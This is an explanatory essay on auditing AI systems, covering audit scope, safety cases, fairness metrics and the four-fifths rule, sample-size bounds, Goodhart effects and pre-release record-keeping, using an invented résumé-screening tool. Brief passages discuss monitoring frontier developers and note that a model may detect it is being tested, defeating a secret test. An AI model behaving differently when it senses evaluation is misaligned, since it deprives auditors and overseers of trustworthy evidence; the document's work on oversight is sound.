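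Jin and colleagues examined only five reports out of perhaps a hundred, and the laboratories used a reporting template from the developer of STRmix. They deliberately read the requirements leniently, and an accreditor might be stricter. Two of the study's five authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such software. The study doesn't show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any particular trial. Three of the reports predate ASB 018, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance with it, so the study can't show how laboratories behave when they are trying to follow the standard. But the dates also support the study's main point, because if laboratories could satisfy the standard before it was published, it didn't require them to change much.

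Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and any preliminary steps. They also want people other than the standards' users, such as defence lawyers, to help write them, since the users will naturally ask for flexibility. Anyone drafting criteria can borrow a check from this study by imagining the least an auditor could do to satisfy each one. If the third criterion for the résumé tool had only required the employer to "consider the role of recruiters", a paragraph in the vendor's brochure would have satisfied it.

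### Findings about a part

The DNA laboratories tested a program but drew conclusions about the program and an analyst working together. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor examines one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and applies the finding to the whole system, though it may be correct only for what was examined.

They describe four ways this can happen at a frontier developer. One is "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved model. A company's public chatbot might be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. Another is configuration drift. A model's behaviour depends on the filters, tools and instructions around it, so an audit can go out of date when the company relaxes a filter, even if the model hasn't changed.

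Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause harm when software lets it use tools over many steps. Conversely, good controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. An auditor who examines only the public product might find it well defended but miss that the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored on poorly protected servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the product's safeguards.

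Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit, and examine its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. This suits an assessment of the overall risk from a frontier developer, since outsiders may not know that its riskiest model exists. But an employer buying a résumé tool doesn't need an audit of the vendor's data centre, and insisting on one would probably leave most such tools unaudited. A narrow audit is fine if its conclusion is equally narrow. For example, it could usefully report that version 4.2 met three specified criteria at one employer, but that evidence would fall far short of showing that the vendor's software is fair.

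### Procedure or outcome

An auditor can check whether people followed a procedure or whether the result was good enough. A requirement that recruiters open every résumé before rejecting it is a procedural criterion, which an auditor can check in the employer's logs. A requirement that they rescue 40 of 50 strong applicants is a substantive one. Recruiters who open every résumé but pay little attention could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

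After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

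Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised an outside review roughly once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written the required reports and sent them to the right people without judging whether its safeguards were adequate. SaferAI scored G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, higher than Anthropic on external audits, at 90% against 75%. G42 promised annual audits of compliance with its framework and outside advice on its models' capabilities and safeguards. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write that framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the scoring.

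There is a reasonable case for procedural audits. Two reviewers will probably agree on whether a report reached the board, and a missed step can be revealing. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. A substantive audit also requires a definition of acceptable risk, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on providing one.

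But a company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" doing something. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their scoring. They gave credit for describing a process regardless of its quality, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

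When an auditor can measure an outcome, assessing it should be the audit's main objective, and the company's procedures can help explain the result. An auditor can't measure the outcome of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so in that case the auditor needs an argument that connects the company's tests and procedures to a conclusion about safety.

### Auditing a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. A company might begin with the claim that its model won't give attackers serious help with hacking, then break this into smaller claims until it has evidence for each one. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even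 if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

A safety case is more useful to an auditor than a collection of test results, because the company has to explain why the results matter. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help hackers because it failed a set of hacking tests. The auditor can ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, and whether they tested the version now on sale. The auditor can also look for possibilities the argument leaves out, such as a customer giving the model better tools. If a step in the argument fails, the company's stated reason for calling the model safe no longer holds, though this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

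*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce safety cases and governments to consider using them to check compliance with future regulations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", but acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described measures that a safety case could draw on: sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, and protections against misuse after release.

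The company that wants to release the model also writes the safety case and selects the evidence for it. An auditor should therefore find out who can reject a safety case and whether that person has ever done so. If not, the safety case may be a formality.

### Fixing the plan and widening the scope

An auditor who sets the limits after seeing the results may unintentionally put them just beyond those results. Scientists guard against this through preregistration, which means filing a dated plan of their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistration for audits. The auditor of the résumé tool would file the three criteria, the sample sizes and the rule on missing records before running any tests. If qualified women then passed the cut-off seven percentage points less often than men, nobody could claim that the limit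 had been eight.

Auditors can't foresee every problem. While testing first names, the auditor might discover that the tool can't read scanned résumés and gives everyone who sent one a score of zero, a problem that none of the three criteria covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically meet its commitments while serious risks go unexamined, so they want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which introduced a pilot with four outside research groups in November 2026, lists "scoping and iteration" among its protocols, so the company seems to expect some revision.

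An auditor can keep the criteria fixed and the scope flexible by reporting on every planned criterion and labeling anything added later. The auditor would report the problem with scans as an unplanned finding, with the date and the reason for pursuing it, and could make it a criterion in the next audit. The auditor shouldn't drop a planned criterion because the result is awkward, and the company shouldn't be able to veto an addition. A developer who sees the exact test questions in advance can prepare for them, so the auditor can publish the criteria and leave the questions with a third party until the audit is over.

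### Harms that audits capture poorly

Some harms are hard to turn into criteria because no single company causes them. Brundage and colleagues leave these structural risks out of their design, although they don't oppose auditing them. Their examples include people gradually losing skills as they rely on AI for analysis, and society becoming more vulnerable to power cuts. Hiring could have a similar problem. If most large employers in a city bought the same résumé tool, someone with an unusual career might get rejected everywhere. Each employer could still pass its audit, because none would see the others' rejections.

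Auditors overlook other harms because of where they get their criteria. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence on AI and the encouragement of self-harm among the risks an audit should cover. They find that company policies and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only partly cover this category of risk, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act omit it. An auditor who worked only from those two state laws would have no reason to look for these harms.

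Past audits have also concentrated on certain harms. Of the 62 studies Bandy reviewed, 50 mainly concerned discrimination or distortion. Bandy called for more attention to people who face discrimination on several grounds at once. A tool could produce acceptable results for women overall and for Black applicants overall but still treat Black women badly.

Harms that nobody has thought of are the hardest to audit. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve safety frameworks at 10% or less on their plans to discover new kinds of risk. Auditors can't write criteria for these harms, but they can set aside time to read complaints and talk to rejected applicants, and report what they learn without grading it pass or fail.

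## Choosing metrics and thresholds

To test a claim such as "qualified women do as well as qualified men", an auditor needs a metric and a threshold, the value of the metric at which the verdict changes. A tool can look acceptable on one metric and bad on another for the same applicants, and a sample may be too small to support either verdict.

Suppose the résumé tool scores 2,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B in a year. Recruiters who haven't seen the scores then judge which applicants were qualified.

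| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 500 |
| Applicants who pass | 600 | 130 |
| Qualified applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 480 | 90 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 120 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 26% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 13% |
| Precision | 80% | 69% |

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass.
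- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. For group B it is 0.26 / 0.30, or 0.87.
- The true positive rate is the share of a group's qualified applicants who pass.
- The false positive rate is the share of its unqualified applicants who pass.
- Precision is the share of those who pass who are qualified.

### The four-fifths rule

An impact ratio of 0.87 is above the best-known threshold, the 0.8 of the US four-fifths rule. The rule grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. The court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such requirements if they disproportionately exclude Black applicants and aren't significantly related to job performance, even when the employer doesn't intend to discriminate.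 Lawyers call this disparate impact. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so enforcement agencies needed a way to decide which gaps to pursue. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the rule.

The agencies explain in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* that 0.8 is a rule of thumb and "not intended as a legal definition". When the ratio is below 0.8, they generally expect the employer to show that the selection procedure is valid for the job or otherwise justified. The ratio alone doesn't establish whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully.

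The federal rule (EEOC, 2024) has exceptions in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in atypical applicants from one group. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The agencies give the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. When most people pass, an auditor should compare the rejection rates as well.

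The agencies also start with the whole hiring process, and usually don't pursue a single step if the final hires show no gap. That is a sensible way to ration enforcement, but someone auditing the tool itself shouldn't copy it. If the tool rejects too many women and interviewers later favour women, the totals may balance, but the women the tool rejected still never got an interview.

The rule always had limited legal standing, and even that is now in doubt. Under Title VII the EEOC can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the Guidelines are a non-binding interpretation of the law. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC that this interpretation is unconstitutional because it allows liability for unequal results without regard to the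 employer's likely intent. In the office's view, only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was officially scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

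The Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. New York City's hiring-tool law still relies on impact ratios. But an auditor who uses a threshold of 0.8 should check the Guidelines' current status and have a reason for choosing it other than its long use.

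### How much the sample can show

The ratio of 0.87 describes last year's applicants. An employer deciding whether to keep the tool wants to know how it will treat future applicants, and for that purpose the 2,500 people are a sample. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, calculated using a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

Ratios are lopsided, since they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Statisticians therefore calculate the interval on the logarithm of the ratio, which behaves more symmetrically, and convert back at the end. If x of n applicants pass in each group, the standard error of the log ratio is:

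SE = √(1/x_B − 1/n_B + 1/x_A − 1/n_A)

For the résumé tool this is √(1/130 − 1/500 + 1/600 − 1/2,000), or about 0.083. The interval is then:

exp(ln 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.083) = exp(−0.143 ± 0.162) ≈ 0.74 to 1.02

The data are compatible with equal treatment and also with a ratio well below 0.8. If group B had only 100 applicants and 26 passed, the ratio would still be 0.87, but the interval would widen to about 0.62 to 1.21. The smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. If group A and both selection rates stayed the same, group B would need about 5,700 applicants for the whole interval to lie above 0.8.

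The formula is rough when only a handful of people pass, but it can still show that a ratio is too uncertain to rely on. In one of the agencies' examples, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women, for a ratio of 0.67. The interval runs from about 0.08 to 5.6, so the ratio is useless as evidence. The agencies also have a check that needs no formula. They generally consider the numbers too small to act on if replacing one selected person with someone from the other group would reverse which group has the higher rate.

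A significance test alone is a poor substitute for the ratio. The agencies chose a rule of thumb partly because such tests often miss large, real differences in small samples. In very large samples, the tests can flag very small differences. If a tool passed 30% of 100,000 men and 29.5% of 100,000 women, the difference would be statistically significant even though the ratio would be 0.98. An auditor should report the ratio, the interval and the raw counts so that readers can judge the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence.

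### A different metric, a different verdict

The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants were qualified. The tool passes 60% of qualified applicants in group A but only 45% in group B. The 95% interval for this gap of 15 percentage points is about 7 to 23 points, so even its lower end exceeds the five-point limit in the example criteria. The tool therefore clearly fails on true positive rate, although it meets the four-fifths rule of thumb.

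The false positive rates help explain the disagreement. The tool is worse at judging people from group B, and it passes 13% of the unqualified applicants in that group, compared with 10% in group A. These extra passes raise group B's selection rate and offset some of the qualified applicants the tool wrongly rejected. If the false positive rate had been 10% in both groups, 120 people from group B would have passed instead of 130, and the impact ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

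For hiring, the true positive rate has a better claim to be the main metric, because it measures how often people who deserved an interview get one. But the result depends on who decides which applicants deserved one. If "qualified" means that an applicant resembles people whom managers used to rate highly, the metric reflects the managers' prejudices. The employer's performance records don't solve this, because they cover only the people it hired. The blind recruiters can assess applicants who weren't hired, but they have to read a lot of résumés, including those the tool rejected, and they may have prejudices too.

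The impact ratio is cruder than a comparison of true positive rates, but it takes less work to compute, and a vendor can't improve it by redefining who counts as qualified. An auditor who can measure both should report both. If the impact ratio is low and the true positive rates are equal, the auditor should closely examine how qualified people were identified before accepting that the groups differ in qualifications.

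### Why fairness measures conflict

The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified. In the example it is 40% in both groups, so a better tool could treat them equally on every metric in the table. When base rates differ, no tool that makes ordinary mistakes can do this.

Suppose group B has only 100 qualified applicants among its 500, a base rate of 20%, while group A's base rate stays at 40%. A new tool has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In group B it passes 60 qualified and 40 unqualified people, 100 in all. The selection rate is 20% for group B and 30% for group A, so the impact ratio is 0.67. Precision is 60% for group B and 80% for group A. The tool has equal error rates but fails the four-fifths rule. Recruiters may also begin to distrust its passes for group B if they notice that those applicants are less often qualified.

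Equalizing one metric across the two groups makes another unequal. Equal selection rates would require the tool to pass 150 people from group B, but with equal error rates it passes 100. To match group A's precision while still passing 60 qualified people from group B, the tool could pass only 15 unqualified ones, which would lower group B's false positive rate from 10% to 3.75%.

The general relationship is short. If b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate:

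selection rate = bt + (1 − b)f

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If t and f are the same in both groups but b isn't, the selection rates can match only when t equals f, which makes the tool no better than a lottery. Precision can match only when f is zero, so the tool never passes an unqualified person, or when t is zero and f isn't, so nobody who passes is qualified and precision is zero in both groups. Even a perfect tool would have unequal selection rates, passing 40% of one group and 20% of the other.

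This conflict was behind much of the argument about COMPAS, the criminal-risk score. ProPublica found that false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants. The vendor replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which is a claim about precision. Both findings could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

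A vendor may use this mathematics to excuse any gap, so the auditor should calculate the base rates first. Base rates can also mislead, since recorded reoffending depends on whom the police arrest, and an estimate of who is qualified depends on who made it. Where base rates really differ, somebody has to choose which error matters most. For a hiring tool, the worst error is probably rejecting qualified people. For software that flags families for a child-abuse investigation, false alarms and missed cases are both so serious that reporting a single headline metric would be irresponsible.

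### Small subgroups

Overall ratios can hide a badly treated subgroup. Suppose 400 white men, 400 white women, 400 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool passes 15% of the Black women and 30% of each other group. The selection rate is then 27% for women and 30% for men, a ratio of 0.90. Comparing Black applicants with white applicants also gives 0.90. Yet Black women pass at half the rate of everyone else, and the 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.31 to 0.80.

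The agencies' guidance doesn't require this comparison. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup defined by both. That may have been reasonable for a typing test, but software that learns from past decisions can pick up a pattern that affects only one combination of race and sex. The guidance also doesn't require annual calculations for groups that make up less than 2% of the labour force or applicants, though employers must keep records on them.

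Each extra division into subgroups leaves the auditor with smaller samples and more comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The auditor should choose the most important subgroups in advance and label other findings as exploratory. For a small group, it helps to send matched test résumés or, if the tool hasn't changed, to combine several years of data. If the sample is still too small, the report should describe the result as unknown, because readers may take "no significant difference" as good news even when the audit had little chance of finding a difference.

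### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures are unacceptable even if they happen only once in a thousand uses. The résumé tool might mix up two applicants' files, or a chatbot might tell someone to take a lethal dose of medicine. If an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no such failure, the failure rate could still be well above zero.

Let p be the true failure rate. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean run, the auditor sets this chance to 5%:

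(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the true rate were 0.1%, an auditor running 300 tests would find no failures 74% of the time.

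Whether a 0.1% failure rate is good enough depends on how heavily the system is used. A product that handles a million requests a day could fail 1,000 times daily. Aviation's limit is one failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure, so engineers who make such claims need other evidence, such as backup components and an analysis of how each part can fail.

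The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question may all succeed or fail together, so they can provide far less information than 300 independent tests. Suppose the auditor writes 75 questions in four versions each, and the correlation between results for versions of the same question is 0.2. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. The 300 tests are then equivalent to about 188 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.6%. The tests must also resemble the situations to which the auditor applies the bound. For example, finding no failures on polite questions doesn't bound the failure rate for people who are trying to cause harm.

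NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, warns that the number of tests is limited in practice and that many findings will be probabilistic. Auditors can't avoid either problem, but they can calculate the sample size a threshold requires before agreeing to it. If the budget covers 300 tests, the audit can't show that a system meets a criterion of "fewer than one failure in 1,000".

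### Whether a test measures the right thing

An auditor of a hiring tool can count the applicants who pass, but the qualities people want from a general-purpose model, such as truthfulness or good judgment, have no obvious unit. The auditor has to use a test as a proxy, so the audit depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the intended quality.

Employers have faced the same problem with tests for people. The Uniform Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a hiring test is valid, and each has a counterpart in AI auditing:

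| Evidence | For a hiring test | For a test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict performance in the job | Scores predict how often the model fails in real use |
| Content | The test contains important parts of the job | The questions resemble the tasks users give the model |
| Construct | The test measures a trait that the job requires | The test measures the stated ability, rather than memory or luck |

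An auditor can use the table to reject weak evidence. Suppose a vendor says its résumé tool is reliable because the underlying model does well on university physics questions. Answering those questions doesn't resemble reading a résumé, so the vendor would have to show that higher physics scores predict fewer hiring mistakes. NIST also acknowledges that some objectives can't be turned into testable criteria. In that case, the auditor should either measure a narrower quality and report it under its own name, or use interviews and expert judgment.

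People's intuitions about difficulty are an unreliable guide to what a test measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and AI models on deliberately simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The categories that people found hardest tended to be easiest for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models were among the least accurate at counting objects. A logic test that helps an employer choose a careful person may therefore be poor evidence that a model is careful.

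The same research shows that making a valid test takes a lot of work. The team began its final checks with 315 sets of questions. It dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people could solve the original question, then removed another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that had changed the task, which left 136. An auditor who uses an existing benchmark without checking it may be measuring some of these same faults.

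### Average and consistent performance

Most test scores are averages, but a user may care more about whether the system works every time. Kelly and colleagues, all at Google, measured both. They asked 18 models 544 questions, six times each, grouped into 136 sets of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When passing a set required correct answers on four tries at each of its four questions, 16 in all, those models passed an average of 86% of the sets.

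To estimate this stricter score, the researchers calculate, for each question, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six recorded are all correct. If c of the six are correct, the chance is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. They then multiply the chances for the four questions to get the score for the set. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its average is 96% (23 of 24 answers correct), but the fourth question scores 5/15, so the set scores 33%.

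Small differences in average scores can therefore become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. But an auditor can't calculate consistency from the average alone. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across questions and tries, its single-try score of 97.8% would imply about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It scored 92.4% because it tended to fail the same few questions each time. Such failures are easier to find and work around than ones that appear once in six tries.

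The right metric and threshold depend on how people use the system. A programmer who can check each answer and try again may be satisfied if one attempt in four succeeds. An employer who runs thousands of résumés through a tool without checking the results needs consistency, such as getting the same result when an applicant swaps two harmless sentences.

An auditor shouldn't apply the 86% directly to a product. The researchers selected questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so ordinary simple questions would probably produce fewer failures. Images also caused many of the errors. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only sets and 64% to 89% on sets with images, and the text-only scores are more relevant to a tool that reads typed résumés. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63% at low reasoning effort and 81% at high effort, so an auditor should test the setting that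 customers will get.

The researchers counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67% to 63%. That is reasonable for measuring whether users get a correct answer, but not for measuring whether the model can count.

### Who sets the threshold, and against what baseline

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, rather than just confirm the ones a company has chosen. Auditors should have that freedom over technical choices such as sample size and question design. But deciding how many qualified people a tool may wrongly reject means judging whose losses are acceptable, and an auditor has no special authority to do that. A regulator or legislature should set that limit where it can. Otherwise the client should set it with people the errors would harm, and publish the reasons. The vendor can supply facts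 about what is achievable but shouldn't have the final say.

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide who has the burden of proof. The résumé tool's impact ratio has an interval of 0.74 to 1.02, which includes the threshold of 0.8. The tool therefore fails if the vendor must show that the ratio is above 0.8, and passes if the auditor must show that it is below. With small groups this choice decides almost every case, because even a fair tool will often fail under the first rule and even a bad one will usually pass under the second. For decisions that can deprive people of a job, it seems better to put the burden on the vendor, but allow a provisional result while the employer collects more data.

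A baseline can make a threshold less arbitrary. For a hiring tool, the obvious baseline is the process it replaces. If recruiters used to find 50% of qualified applicants in both groups, and the tool finds 60% in group A and 45% in group B, it is better for group A but worse for group B, and a higher average wouldn't excuse that. Another useful baseline is the best available alternative. Under the Guidelines, employers should prefer the procedure with the smaller adverse impact when two are about equally valid. The Office of Legal Counsel, which rejects much of the Guidelines, still lets plaintiffs rely on an equally effective practice that causes less disparate impact, if they have specific evidence of one. So if an auditor finds that a different cut-off would select equally good people with a smaller gap, that finding is important whether or not the 0.8 threshold stays in use.

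Human baselines need the same scrutiny as the system's own score. People in the study by Kelly and colleagues answered 91% of the final original questions correctly, less than the best models' 96% to 98% across all questions. But the researchers had removed questions that many people got wrong and chosen ones that some models got wrong. They also didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly. If errors were independent, a person with 91% accuracy would have about a one-in-five chance of answering correctly 16 times in a row. The 86% result shows that models are less consistent than their averages suggest, but not that they are less consistent than people.

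### When the metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The impact ratio is easy to manipulate. The vendor could lower the cut-off until 96% of group A and 90% of group B pass, which would raise the ratio from 0.87 to 0.94. Recruiters would then have 2,370 résumés to consider instead of 730. If they read only the top 730, they would be choosing from the same people as before.

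An employer could also reach a target by treating the groups differently, such as by setting a separate cut-off for each. The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection to disparate-impact rules is that they push employers towards such decisions. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this broke Title VII, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. A low ratio is a reason to find out what the tool is doing. Even if the office is wrong about the Constitution, adjusting the results until the ratio looks right can leave the cause in place and create a new legal problem.

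For general-purpose models, the most common shortcut is to train on the test questions or very similar ones. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Auditors can do the same and replace questions as they leak, although even a secret test can fail if the model detects that it is being tested. Auditors can also track a second metric that is harder to influence. For the résumé tool, this might be the share of qualified applicants in each group who get an interview. If the impact ratio rises for a year while that share stays the same, the vendor has probably improved the metric without changing hiring.

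## Building in auditability before release

The developer has to decide what to record before there is anything to audit, because later tests can't recover reasons nobody wrote down. For each record, it helps to ask who will need it and what they couldn't find out without it.

### What to record at each stage

At the design stage, the vendor of the résumé tool should write down what a high score is meant to predict, which alternatives it rejected and why, and who answers for each decision. An auditor derives criteria from the tool's stated purpose. If nobody wrote that purpose down, the vendor can wait for the results and then announce whichever purpose the tool serves. A court or regulator may also want to know whether an equally good method would have produced a smaller gap between groups, which is very hard to establish two years later if the rejected alternatives exist only in people's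 memories. The record should give the names of the people responsible as well as their job titles, because an entry like "the product team" is useless once the team has dissolved.

Data records should cover where each batch came from, what the company told the people whose data it contains, who labelled it and under what instructions, and which version of the dataset went into which model. A privacy regulator will want the consent records. For a hiring tool, the labels need the most detail, because they record somebody's opinion of who is a good employee. Suppose two managers independently rated 200 employees and agreed on only 120. An auditor would need to see both ratings, not just the final one, to know that the tool learned from unreliable opinions. Verma and colleagues warn of poor labelling and inaccuracies, especially in data from outside suppliers. A developer that buys data should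 require the labelling records in the contract, since it can't reconstruct them.

The central document for training is a lineage record, which links each released model to everything that went into it, including the versions of the data and code, the configuration file with the training settings, and any existing model the developer started from. An auditor can follow the links backwards from a strange score to the data that may have caused it, or forwards from a bad batch of data to every product it affected. If the vendor learns that one office invented its managers' ratings, it can use the record to identify the model versions that used them and warn the affected customers.

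Training again with the same code, data and settings doesn't guarantee an identical model. Large training runs split their arithmetic across many chips, and differences in the order of the sums can change the result slightly. The developer should therefore keep the released weights and some earlier checkpoints. If the résumé tool started marking down career breaks after the vendor added a new dataset, an auditor could find this by comparing checkpoints from before and after the addition.

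Compute records show which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, so they are a good check on whether the other records are complete. If the vendor's cloud bill covers 5,000 chip-hours and the documented runs add up to 3,200, the auditor can ask about the other 1,800. Those hours may have gone to crashed jobs, or to a version that performed badly and is missing from the files. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors of frontier developers should see.

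Developers should number every test run before it starts and keep every result. Suppose a biased version of the tool has a 30% chance of passing a small bias test by luck. If the vendor tries the test on five separate samples, the tool has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of passing at least once. An auditor who receives only the passing report will be misled, but could tell from a missing number that there were other runs. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows outsiders "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

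The last thing to record before release is the release decision, including who approved it, which results they had seen, what conditions they set and who objected. Without this record, an auditor can't tell whether the company knew about a risk and accepted it or never noticed it.

### Group labels and privacy

Comparing groups requires knowing each applicant's group, but privacy law discourages companies from holding some of this information. EU law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, which companies may process only in limited circumstances. Sex isn't a special category, so a European vendor can usually test for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

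The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, lets some organisations process special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this exception, which had covered only providers of high-risk systems, to organisations that use them, such as employers. Organisations must keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

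These safeguards protect applicants but make audits harder. On a plain reading, the vendor can't give ethnicity data to an outside auditor, and by the following year it may have had to delete the data. A partial solution is for the auditor to write the analysis code and the vendor's staff to run it, so that the auditor receives only the number of applicants and passes in each group. Those counts are enough to calculate an impact ratio, and the vendor can keep them after deleting the personal data, as long as no group is so small that its counts identify someone. A later auditor could check the arithmetic, but not whether the vendor had put people in the right groups.

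### A short evidence record

A summary record for version 4.2 of the résumé tool might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict a manager's rating of a call-centre worker after six months |
| Rejected alternative | A typing and listening test, which the vendor judged too slow for applicants |
| Owners | Ana Ruiz, head of product; Tom Okoro, data lead |
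| Data | Snapshot 17: 41,200 applications from 2019 to 2024, from three offices of one employer |
| Consent | The application form mentioned "improving recruitment" but not AI |
| Labels | One rating per worker, with no second opinion |
| Group data | Sex known for 71% of applicants, ethnicity for none |
| Training | Code version, settings file, name and version of the underlying language model, final weights, six checkpoints, 310 chip-hours |
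| Rewards and penalties | Reward for matching the manager's rating, no penalty on written explanations |
| Tests | Runs 1 to 14, all kept; the first two builds failed the test with paired names and the third passed |
| Release decision | Ruiz approved the third build; Okoro objected that nobody had tested career breaks |

An auditor could plan much of the work from this page. Given Okoro's objection, the auditor might test career breaks first. The auditor should also repeat the paired-name test with fresh résumés, in case the vendor adjusted the third build until it passed the old ones. The consent entry may itself be a legal problem. The vendor has no evidence about ethnicity, so any claim that the tool is "free of bias" would be unsupported on that point.

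Each entry in the table should point to a dated file. An auditor who can't open the results of run 2 has to take the vendor's word for why it failed.

### Datasheets and model cards

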